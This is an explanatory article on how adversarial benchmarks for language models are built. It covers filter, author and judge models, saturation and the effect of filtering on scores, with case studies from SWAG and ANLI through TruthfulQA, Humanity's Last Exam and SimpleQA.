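# Adversarial Benchmarks Built with Strong Language Models

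## What makes a dataset adversarial, and the three roles a model can play in building it

An adversarial benchmark is a test for AI systems that its builders made hard on purpose by writing or keeping questions that a particular model gets wrong. Researchers have built such tests for language models since about 2018, at first with small models that are now outdated and more recently with some of the strongest models available. Scores on these tests are harder to interpret than scores on an ordinary exam.

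### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a collection of items plus a rule for scoring them. An item is one question or problem, together with whatever a grader needs to score it. This is usually an answer key, which records the answer the builders considered correct and may be wrong. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's answer matches the key. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) distinguishes the benchmark from the task, which is the skill researchers care about. For example, reading comprehension is a task, and a few thousand multiple-choice items about personal stories in English are one attempt to measure it. Nobody can prove that a given set of items measures the skill faithfully, and much of the dispute over adversarial benchmarks is about whether their items do.

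Benchmarks also become saturated over time, meaning that leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects, was once difficult for language models, but by early 2025 the leading ones scored above 90% on it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave this as their reason for building *Humanity's Last Exam*, a harder exam of 2,500 items. Experts wrote the items, and an item went forward to human review only if several leading models failed it.

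In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and the fifth-best model by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then computed exp(−R²), an index that approaches 1 as the gap disappears into noise. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was 0.7 or more, which they class as high saturation. That count depends on how they calculated the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. For a benchmark with 10,000 items whose top five models score between 90% and 92%, the index is 0.78 with the square root and practically zero with the full count. In their own sensitivity check, switching to the full count left the order of the benchmarks much as it was (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of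 them stayed in the same class. The ordering from less to more saturated therefore looks reliable, but the proportion classed as highly saturated is uncertain.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a sound benchmark may simply mean that models have mastered the task. But ranking the leading models then requires either more items or harder ones, and adding enough items quickly becomes expensive. Bowman and Dahl calculate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many, even though both improvements remove a twentieth of a model's errors.

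Hard items are therefore the cheap solution, and developers have moved towards them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* is one place to see the shift: this 2026 survey found no MMLU score in the published results for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, whose developers prefer newer and harder tests. (Developers can have other reasons for leaving a score out, cost and marketing among them, as the survey also notes.)

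### What counts as adversarial

A dataset is adversarial if someone chose or wrote its items because some model fails them. One way to check is to ask whether using a different model would have changed which items ended up in the set. If it would have, the set is adversarial.

A merely difficult exam does not meet this condition. If specialists write hard items from their own knowledge without trying them on a model, the contents of the dataset don't depend on any model. Models may do terribly on it, but that is a finding about the models, since nobody chose the items to make them fail. The two methods combine easily, as in Humanity's Last Exam, where experts wrote difficult questions and only those that models failed went through.

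In perturbation, a more closely related method, a researcher starts from an item that a model already solves and edits the text until the model fails. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does this with 285 MMLU items and three open models of seven to eight billion parameters. It aims to edit each question so that one chosen model, which solved the original, now gets it wrong while the other models do as well as before. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists perturbation as one of three common ways to build an adversarial dataset, along with filtering out easy items and having people write items with a model in the loop. There is still good reason to treat perturbation separately, because each edited item can be compared with its original, and the fall in accuracy between the two measures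 how brittle the model is. An item that survived a filter has no original to compare it with, so a failure on it could have many causes.

People also use "adversarial" to describe attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. In this work, known as red-teaming, a tester tries to get the model to do something it should refuse, such as giving instructions for a weapon. A red-teaming attempt succeeds when the model does something forbidden, whereas an adversarial benchmark item succeeds when the model gives a wrong answer. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, makes the same distinction and excludes red-team testing from its best-practice document for evaluators. In practice, the two fields overlap somewhat because they share tools and vocabulary.

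### Who the adversary is

That borrowing has left "adversary" with two nearly opposite meanings.

In papers from around 2020, the adversary is the model that items are meant to fool. Phang and colleagues report experiments with 18 "adversary models", each used in turn to filter the dataset by removing the items it answered correctly. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, uses the word in the same way when he warns that models similar to the adversary will also do badly.

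In newer work, "adversary" often refers to the model that does the fooling, whereas in 2020 it would have referred to the models being fooled. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) proposes a pipeline in which an "adversary agent" drafts prompts, and a draft enters the benchmark only if its success rate against a suite of other models reaches a set threshold.

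The confusion matters because a model tends to score too low on items picked against it but may score too high on items it wrote or graded. "Adversary model" is still a useful umbrella term for any model used to make a dataset harder, but it is better to name the model's role when the difference matters.

A filter model is a model whose failures determine which candidate items stay in the dataset. In adversarial filtering, the builder runs the filter model on a finished pool of candidates and removes every one it gets right. The builder can also run the model while people write items, so that the writers see immediately whether it gets each new item wrong.

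An author model writes the items and sometimes the answer keys. For example, *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a model to invent a decoy question in the style of an existing one, answer it, and spread the answer across at least three documents that contain nothing of the original answer. The decoys add irrelevant material that makes the right information harder to find.

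A judge model decides whether an answer is right, or whether a piece of behaviour counts as a failure. When a judge is used to build the dataset, its mistakes change which items end up in it. If the judge marks a good answer as a failure, the item is included as a "hard" one. If it passes a bad answer, a useful item is dropped and nobody notices.

The third role is that of the tested model, whose score on the finished benchmark is reported. This model may also have helped build the benchmark.

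One model can fill several of these roles at once. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) started from 45 hand-written prompts, each with a fixed description of correct behaviour. An author model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrote a prompt, for example by adding a misleading constraint, and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered it. Three judge models then voted on whether the answer was a failure, and GPT-4o-mini settled split votes. If the answer was not judged a failure, the author model tried again, up to five times. All 45 prompts ended in a confirmed failure, which is unsurprising because Khandelwal deliberately chose a weak model to attack.

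The study is too small to settle much, but it shows how one model can fill several roles. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the rewrites and was also one of the judges, voting "failure" on 44 of the 45. GPT-4o-mini broke ties and also took over as author whenever the first rewrite had not worked. Khandelwal also checked whether 15 of the prompts would fool a stronger model, and used Llama 3.3 70B for that test, so the same model was author, judge and tested model. A preliminary reading suggested that a good share of the prompts did fool it. This overlap is odd, and it would be hard to describe if "adversary" were the only word for all three roles.

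### A thousand candidates

To see how filtering affects a score, suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate items, all with correct answer keys, and a filter model that solves 900 of them. The builder discards those 900 and publishes the remaining 100 as a benchmark.

The filter model scores zero on this benchmark, though it solved 90% of the pool. A model that solved 990 of the 1,000 candidates would have left 10 items, and one that solved 300 would have left 700, but each would score zero on the items it left. The score therefore doesn't measure how good the filter model is. Bowman makes the general point that if a model makes any errors, someone can assemble a test set on which it scores zero. The same is true of people, since careful readers sometimes disagree with the majority about what a sentence implies, and a reader would score zero on a test set made up only of their own disagreements.

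In practice the filter model usually scores a little above zero, because language models answer with some randomness. Suppose the filter model always solves 890 of the 1,000 candidates, never solves 90, and solves the last 20 half of the time. With one rollout (a single sampled attempt) per item, it will typically fail the 90 and about 10 of the 20. On a second run over those 100 survivors, it will get about 5 right, so its score rises from 0% to 5% even though the model has not changed. Phan and colleagues attribute models' above-zero scores on their exam at release to this kind of noise, and they warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

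For any other model, the score depends on how many of the filter model's failures it shares:

score on the benchmark = 1 − (failures shared with the filter model ÷ failures of the filter model)

The table applies this formula to three invented models, ignoring the randomness.

| Model | Failures among the 1,000 candidates | Shared with the filter model | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy on the 100 kept |
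|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| Model A, unrelated errors | 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Model B, similar errors | 100 | 80 | 90% | 20% |
| Model C, weaker but different | 200 | 40 | 80% | 60% |

The filter model, A and B are equally accurate on the full pool, but their benchmark scores range from 0% to 90%. Model C makes twice as many errors as B on the full pool, yet scores 40 points higher on the benchmark, because most of its errors are among the 900 items that the builder discarded. This illustrates Bowman and Dahl's objection that adversarial filtering rewards models for being different without being better.

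Real models are a long way from Model A, but they are not copies of one another either. In 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on one legal benchmark. The best model reached 90.5%, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the items. A builder who used the best model as a filter would have kept the 9.5% of items it got wrong. All 15 models failed on only 1.6%, so at least one of the other fourteen answered about five in every six of the kept items correctly. With that many models and multiple-choice options, a few of those correct answers are bound to be lucky guesses. When several models did fail an item, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

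Shared wrong answers of this kind also appear in larger samples. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on MMLU items and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. This suggests that models fail for common reasons, although it is not quite the overlap used in the formula, because it covers only items that both models failed. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. A strong filter model may therefore have more in common with its strongest rivals than one would expect from their different makers.

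Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, come closer to the overlap itself. If two models fail independently with probabilities p and q, then among the items that at least one of them fails, both fail on a share of

pq ÷ (p + q − pq)

For the filter model and Model A, with p = q = 0.1, that is about 5%, or ten items that both models fail out of 190 that at least one fails. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models on ten benchmarks with a chance baseline built on this formula, counting a shared failure only when both models gave the same wrong answer. The excess over chance, with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose free-form writing had the most similar sequential patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Even the least similar pairs therefore failed together more often than chance predicts, and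 the excess was about twice as large for the most similar ones. A builder's choice of filter model thus also affects, unintentionally, which other models do badly on the dataset.

The example assumed that all 1,000 answer keys were correct. If some are wrong, a candidate with a wrong key survives whenever the filter model gives the true answer, because that answer is marked as an error. Ambiguous wording can let an item through in much the same way. For any benchmark that a model helped to make hard, we therefore need to check whether the surviving items are good tests of the intended skill and whether they are fair to every tested model, including the ones that did the filtering, writing or judging.

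## Datasets built against weaker models, 2018 to 2021

Researchers built the first adversarial datasets to stop models from taking shortcuts. Around 2018, researchers noticed that models could answer many benchmark items without reading the part that was supposed to matter. The clearest case was natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a text implies a second sentence (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing, which is right about a third of the time. But when Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained the language model RoBERTa on hypotheses alone in *Adversarial NLI*, it scored 72% on SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task.

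RoBERTa could do this because people who write thousands of items fall into habits that a model can learn. They may put more negations into false hypotheses, for example. Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts. The models of the time were especially prone to exploit them because they needed fine-tuning, which is extra training on labelled examples of one task. Those examples usually came from the same dataset as the test items, so a model could learn the writers' habits from thousands of examples before the test.

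### SWAG and HellaSwag

In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) had a language model write the wrong answers to try to avoid the habits of human writers. SWAG has 113,000 multiple-choice items about what happens next in a video, each made from two consecutive captions. Each item shows the first caption and the subject of the second, and the correct ending is the rest of the second caption. In one item, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage. In the correct ending she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and in one of the three wrong ones she "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll". An LSTM, a standard kind of neural network at the time, wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each item.

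Machine-written text contains patterns that can give it away, so the team used adversarial filtering to find the wrong endings that were hardest to tell from real ones. Each context started with a working set of wrong endings from the pool. On each pass, the program trained a classifier on a random 80% of the contexts to separate real endings from generated ones. In the other 20%, it replaced up to two endings per context that the classifier had identified as generated, using others that the classifier rated more likely to be real. Then it drew a new split and repeated the process. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

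The filter model combined four small classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length and word choice, because style shouldn't reveal what happens next in a video. This kind of filtering changes only the wrong answers, whereas the filter in the thousand-candidate example removed whole items.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the results. The team kept an item if a worker ranked the real ending first or second out of six, which happened 73.7% of the time. The best model scored 59.2% on the finished dataset, where guessing gives 25%. Five workers voting together scored 88% on a sample of 100 items. One model scored about 43% when it saw only the endings, which was an early warning sign.

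BERT, a stronger language model from Google, soon scored over 86% on SWAG, mostly by learning to recognise the LSTM's writing. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) showed this in *HellaSwag* by retraining BERT on altered versions of the dataset. Removing the context reduced its accuracy only from 86.7% to 74.8%, and scrambling the words of each ending lowered accuracy by less than ten points. With both changes, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the 59.2% that the best model in the original SWAG study scored on the intact items.

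Making BERT the filter model fixed the problem only when a stronger model than the LSTM also wrote the endings. When the team filtered the LSTM's endings with BERT-Large, the bigger of two versions of BERT, BERT-Large's accuracy stalled at about 75%. The model recognized so many of the LSTM's endings as machine-written that the pool held too few good replacements. When GPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote the endings instead, accuracy dropped below 30%.

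For HellaSwag, GPT generated the wrong endings and BERT-Large filtered them. The team also added contexts from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and tested endings of different lengths. After filtering, BERT scored about 35% on one-sentence endings, 40% on two sentences and 50% on three, probably because GPT has more chances to make errors in a longer text. The team chose two-sentence endings because they were hard for BERT but easy for people.

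After filtering, BERT scored at chance (25.5%) on the video captions, but people got only 60% right because many machine-generated endings were as plausible as the real ones. Over several rounds, workers marked the realistic generated endings and the team replaced them, which raised human accuracy to 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, so some of the apparent difficulty had come from items with more than one good answer.

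The finished dataset has 70,000 items. BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people 95.6%. BERT-Large did better than every other model tested, even though it had been the filter, while the filter model in the thousand-candidate example scored zero. The difference probably arose because Zellers and colleagues retrained BERT from its starting point on every pass. The endings had to fool many differently trained versions of BERT on average, so no single version was bound to fail every item. The human checks also made the items easier again. The choice of filter still mattered. When the team filtered WikiHow endings with BERT-Base, which is about a third of the size of BERT-Large, BERT-Large scored 63%.

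### AFLite and WinoGrande

Filtering wrong endings requires a large supply of them. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", removes whole items instead, so it can run on datasets that people have already written. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to make a harder version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles written by experts. A typical puzzle reads "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the solver must decide what "it" refers to. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. By 2019, models scored around 90% on a variant of this test.

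Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 new sentences in such pairs, called twins, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Three other workers checked each sentence, and about 53,000 passed. AFLite then filtered these in the following steps.

1. Turn the items into vectors. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 items and set those aside for good. For each of the other 47,000, they stored the list of numbers with which RoBERTa represents it internally.
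2. Train many weak classifiers. The program draws 10,000 items at random and trains a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is, to predict the right option from the vector. The classifier then predicts the answers to all the items outside the draw. The program does this 64 times with new draws.
3. Score each item by the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
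5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than 500 reach the threshold, or when fewer than 10,000 items remain.

In the first round, each item falls outside about 50 of the 64 draws. An item that the classifiers get right 45 times out of 50 scores 0.9 and is a candidate for removal, while one they get right 30 times scores 0.6 and stays. Cutting the dataset to its final 12,282 items took more than 60 rounds. The method is lightweight because RoBERTa computes the vectors only once.

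Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, worked out what the procedure approximates. The ideal would be to find, among all subsets above some minimum size, the one on which simple classifiers do worst on items they haven't seen. Nobody can search all the subsets, because their number grows exponentially. But for any given subset S, the expected accuracy is just the average of the item scores:

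expected accuracy on S = (1 ÷ number of items in S) × sum of the scores p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability that a classifier trained without item i predicts it correctly. Removing the items with the highest scores is therefore a sensible way to lower the average. Because each removal changes what the classifiers can learn from the remaining items, this method isn't guaranteed to find the best subset, and the program recomputes the scores in each round.

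AFLite assumes that a logistic regression can't reason about whether a trophy fits into a suitcase, so if it predicts the answer anyway, it must be using some regular pattern. Some of the removed items do contain such a pattern. In one, a monkey loves to play with balls but ignores blocks "because he found them exciting", and matching the positive word to the positively described object is enough to solve it. But the regression's input vectors come from a RoBERTa model already trained on the task, so an item can also be predictable because RoBERTa has captured its meaning, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

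Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data with a known shortcut. They arranged points in concentric circles, which a linear classifier can't separate, and gave three quarters of the points an extra feature that revealed the answer. AFLite removed many of the points with that feature. Afterwards the linear classifier failed again, while a more flexible one still solved the task. On SNLI, where nobody knows all the shortcuts, AFLite kept about a third of the training items, and the best model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. RoBERTa trained on the filtered items did better on several outside tests designed to catch shortcuts, which suggests that AFLite had removed at least some real ones. Other models can replace RoBERTa for computing the vectors, and Phang and colleagues later used 18 adversary models in turn.

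On WinoGrande, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%, while guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa's score depended on training with about 41,000 items, most of which AFLite had removed from the benchmark. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it only on the 9,248 filtered training items, it did no better than chance. The smaller training set doesn't explain this, because RoBERTa scored 74.7% when trained on about 10,000 unfiltered items. So RoBERTa learned to solve the remaining items from those the filter had rejected as too predictable. It may have learned the real skill from easy examples, or the benchmark may still have contained weaker versions of the patterns that made the rejected items predictable, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

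AFLite also damaged the design of the puzzles. It scores each sentence separately, so it can remove one twin and keep the other, and the remaining sentence can't test whether a model changes its answer when the key word changes. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the filtered items lack a twin, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. It also argues that many of the remaining sentences aren't proper Winograd schemas, and that a later system reached 91.2% without much progress in common sense. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that researchers often report scores on the 1,267 validation items because the test answers are not public.

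### ANLI

AFLite can only choose among items that people have already written. For ANLI, a natural language inference dataset, Nie and colleagues had people write new items to fool the model. A writer received a short text and a target label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. The writer immediately saw the model's answer and the probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.

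When the model was wrong, two other workers labelled the item without a model's help. If both agreed with the writer, the item counted as a verified failure. If they disagreed with each other, a third worker decided. One text describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. Both workers agreed that this follows from the text, but the model answered that the text neither supports nor contradicts it.

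The team ran three rounds and trained a new model on the collected items after each one. The first model was BERT-Large. In the second and third rounds, the writers faced several copies of RoBERTa, and the program picked one at random for each attempt so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The rounds produced about 19,000, 47,000 and 103,000 items. Verified failures made up 18.3% of the items in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The third round added news, fiction and other new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia texts alone the rate fell to 6.9%. The average number of tries per text rose from 3.4 to 6.4, so the models became harder to fool.

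Each test set contains only verified examples that the model in that round got wrong. BERT-Large, the first-round model, therefore scores zero on the first test set, and the RoBERTa models score about 20% on the sets written against them, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Of the models trained on all three rounds, XLNet scored highest, at 55.1% overall.

On the second and third rounds, RoBERTa scored 48.9% and 44.4% with the text, and 46.3% and 42.8% when trained and tested on the hypothesis alone. Nie and colleagues take the small difference as a sign of how hard the items are. It also means that most of RoBERTa's small margin above chance came from patterns in the hypotheses, which the procedure was meant to defeat. The labels look fairly good, though. An expert who reviewed 500 items from each round flagged only 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable.

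### AdversarialQA

The models, training data and some of the texts in ANLI changed between rounds, so its results can't isolate the effect of a stronger adversary. In *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues kept the procedure the same and changed only the model. Their dataset, AdversarialQA, consists of three sets of 12,000 questions each, one written against BiDAF (an older model without BERT's large-scale pretraining), one against BERT-Large and one against RoBERTa-Large.

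A worker read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. The model then highlighted its own answer. The program compared the two answers using F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the worker won if the score was 40% or lower. All three models had trained on SQuAD, an ordinary reading-comprehension dataset in the same format.

| | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
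|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's F1 on SQuAD | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Questions that beat the adversary | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Questions on which at least one of three checkers matched the writer's answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human F1 | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| F1 of RoBERTa after training on SQuAD and all three sets | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| Exact matches by a retrained copy of the adversary | 11.6% | 18.9% | 16.1% |

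In a sample of 100 questions per dataset, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Questions written against stronger models more often required outside knowledge or combining several facts. The questions also reflect each model's weaknesses. BiDAF was bad at comparisons, and 11% of the questions written against it involve one, compared with 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa.

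The questions became harder for people too, but much less so than for models. RoBERTa came within five points of the human score on the questions written against BiDAF and was 21 points behind on those written against RoBERTa. BERT did only slightly better than RoBERTa on the latter set, so the gap wasn't just due to the questions having been written to fool RoBERTa. Part of the human decline may come from faulty questions, since the checkers matched fewer of the writers' answers as the model got stronger. Bartolo and colleagues removed the unmatched questions from their validation and test sets, but they acknowledge that this also removes some valid hard questions and that difficulty and quality are hard to separate.

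The last row of the table shows the effect of chance in training. By design, the original models had no exact matches on the sets built against them. When the team retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, the new copies got 12–19% exactly right. A noticeable part of the weaknesses the writers had found was therefore specific to one copy of a model.

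Questions written against a weak model remained useful for training. After training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, RoBERTa had an F1 of 22.1 on the set written against it. Training on the same number of questions written against BiDAF raised this to 39.9, close to the 41.0 from training on questions written against RoBERTa itself.

### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a permanent website. Visitors or paid workers try to fool a model in a browser, other people check the successful attempts, and the organisers train a stronger model and open a new round. The idea was that a benchmark wouldn't become saturated if its builders kept adding to it.

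Dynabench started with four tasks. It took over ANLI and AdversarialQA and added hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into positive, negative and neutral. The table below shows the four tasks as they stood in 2021. The error rate is the number of failures that people confirmed, divided by the number of examples collected.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed error rate |
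|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues conclude from these rates that the field's tasks were far from solved, though they warn against comparing the rates across tasks. The first rate, 33.2%, is puzzling because Nie and colleagues reported a verified error rate of 9.5% for ANLI's three rounds, which supplied about 169,000 of the 170,294 examples. Perhaps the 33.2% covers only the new fourth round.

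The platform's founders acknowledged several problems with it. People trying to trick a model write unnatural text, though for sentiment analysis it helped to have them edit real reviews instead of starting from nothing. A changing benchmark makes it hard to compare results over time, so the founders suggested testing models on all the rounds, not just the latest. They also admitted that nobody can account for future models, and that they could only hope a mix of current ones was close enough. The method suited tasks in which a program could check the answer against a label or a highlighted phrase, but for free-form writing it was much less clear how to decide whether a model had failed.

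*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended the platform to let developers upload whole models, which the platform itself then tested for speed, memory use and robustness as well as accuracy. *Dynatask* (2022) added software for creating new tasks.

### Small models, crowdworkers and answers that anyone could check

The adversary models in these projects were small by later standards. BERT-Large has about 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Khandelwal chose a weak model to attack in AdversaBench, and even that model has 8 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many.

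Each team had also fine-tuned its adversary model for a single task. A failure could therefore come from a gap in the fine-tuning data, which more data could partly fill, as easily as from a limit of the model. RoBERTa's score on ANLI's second round rose from 19.3% to 44.3% once its training data included that round's training items.

Ordinary crowdworkers did most of the writing and checking, except in the hate-speech task, whose organisers hired and trained analysts. Crowdworkers could do this because the answers depended on everyday knowledge or on a short text they could see. Expertise added little. On the sample of 100 SWAG items, the study's first author scored 85%, while five workers voting together scored 88%. The work was also cheap, at about 20 cents an item for SWAG, 75 cents for AdversarialQA and a dollar for ANLI.

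By 2021, crowdworkers were already finding it harder to write examples that fooled models. In ANLI's later rounds, fewer than one in ten of their examples caused a verified model error, and each one that did took longer to produce than in the first round. Kiela and colleagues expected further progress to depend on linguists who knew where models tend to go wrong.

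## Strong models as filters: keeping the questions they fail

The adversary models of 2018 to 2021 were small, and each was fine-tuned for one task. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) instead used GPT-3, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, as the filter. Its biggest version has 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as BERT-Large. Lin and colleagues wrote all the questions themselves, without crowdworkers.

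### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues wanted questions that a model gets wrong because people often do. The largest GPT-3 model, for example, predicted seven years of bad luck when asked what happens if you smash a mirror. The researchers call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are likely in a model's training text. A model that imitates that text better should produce more of them.

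They wrote the questions in two batches. For the first, they ran each question through GPT-3 several times with random sampling and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used their sense of what had worked against GPT-3 to write 380 "unfiltered" questions, which they did not test on the model.

People then scored each model's answers for truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The study gives average scores for the whole set and the unfiltered part. The averages for the filtered part in the table below are calculated from those two.

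| Model | All 817 questions | Unfiltered (380) | Filtered (437) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (the filter model) | 0.209 | 0.284 | 0.144 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.236 | 0.258 | 0.217 |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 0.330 | 0.378 | 0.288 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.261 | 0.287 | 0.238 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.293 | 0.298 | 0.289 |

The filter model scored about half as high on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones. The other models' scores fell much less, but the smallest GPT-3's still fell by 0.09, so a model's score can drop that much even if it wasn't used as the filter.

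This affects the study's best-known finding, that larger models were generally less truthful. On the full set, truthfulness falls at every step up in size within the GPT-3 family. On the unfiltered questions, it rises slightly at the last step, from the 6.7-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion one, but the rest of the trend holds. GPT-J and its smaller related models were not used to filter questions, and their scores on the unfiltered questions fall from 0.384 at 125 million parameters to 0.287 at 6 billion.

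Lin and colleagues also checked whether odd phrasing caused the failures. They changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these versions. Later models improved on TruthfulQA mainly through extra training. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before training on human feedback and much better afterwards.

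### Humanity's Last Exam

TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so its writers could look up the answers. By 2024, questions of that kind were too easy for the best models, so Phan and colleagues turned to specialists for Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Each submission had to include a question, an answer and an explanation of the solution. The question had to be unambiguous and not answerable with a quick web search.

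The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The prize money comes to $200 per question in the final public set, compared with about $1 per item for ANLI.

The platform tested each question on several models before a contributor could submit it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview, which couldn't read images, also attempted the text-only ones. Contributors could submit a question with an exact answer, such as a number or a name, only if every model failed it. They saw the results before submitting, so the exam combines model filtering with human writing that has a model in the loop.

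Multiple-choice questions needed a more lenient rule because models can guess the right answer. If six models guessed at random among five options, the strict rule would throw out 74% of the questions because at least one model got lucky. Phan and colleagues let a multiple-choice question through if at most one model got it right, which would reduce the loss in this example to 34%.

That is the rule in their appendix. Their main text gives a different one, under which the platform rejected a question if the models did better on average than random guessing. The two rules agree for a text question with five options, because one right answer from six models is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing, and two are 33%. They disagree for an image question with five options, because only four models took part and one right answer is 25%.

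The platform logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. Contributors could revise a question and try again, so an attempt wasn't necessarily a new question. If every attempt involved the whole panel, the filter produced roughly 280,000 to 420,000 model answers.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, with scores from 0 (discard) to 5 (top-notch) and suggestions for improvement. In the second round, the organisers and a group of reviewers who had done especially careful work chose the questions for the exam. Their scoring guide had a category for easy questions that models happened to get wrong, including those that were hard only because the models had no calculator or couldn't run code. Reviewers didn't have to check every solution in full,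 which is one reason wrong answer keys got through.

Phan and colleagues released 3,000 questions in January 2025 and then offered the public a reward for reporting errors. If a model answered a question correctly with search tools but failed it without them, a person checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online. They fixed the public set at 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025 and found that models scored about the same as before. The exam appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The organisers also keep a private set and have used harder questions from it to replace easy ones in HLE-Rolling, a version they continue to update.

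### SimpleQA and BrowseComp

OpenAI used a much looser filter to build SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Paid writers composed a question and its answer, then looked at four answers from OpenAI models. The writer could keep the question if at least one of the four was wrong, and otherwise had to start again.

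For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one version with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let in slightly easier questions, so that the benchmark would also be useful for evaluating smaller models.

A second writer then answered each question without seeing the first writer's answer, and the team kept the question only if the two answers agreed. A third person answered 1,000 of the remaining questions as a final check. Wei and colleagues estimate from the disagreements that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

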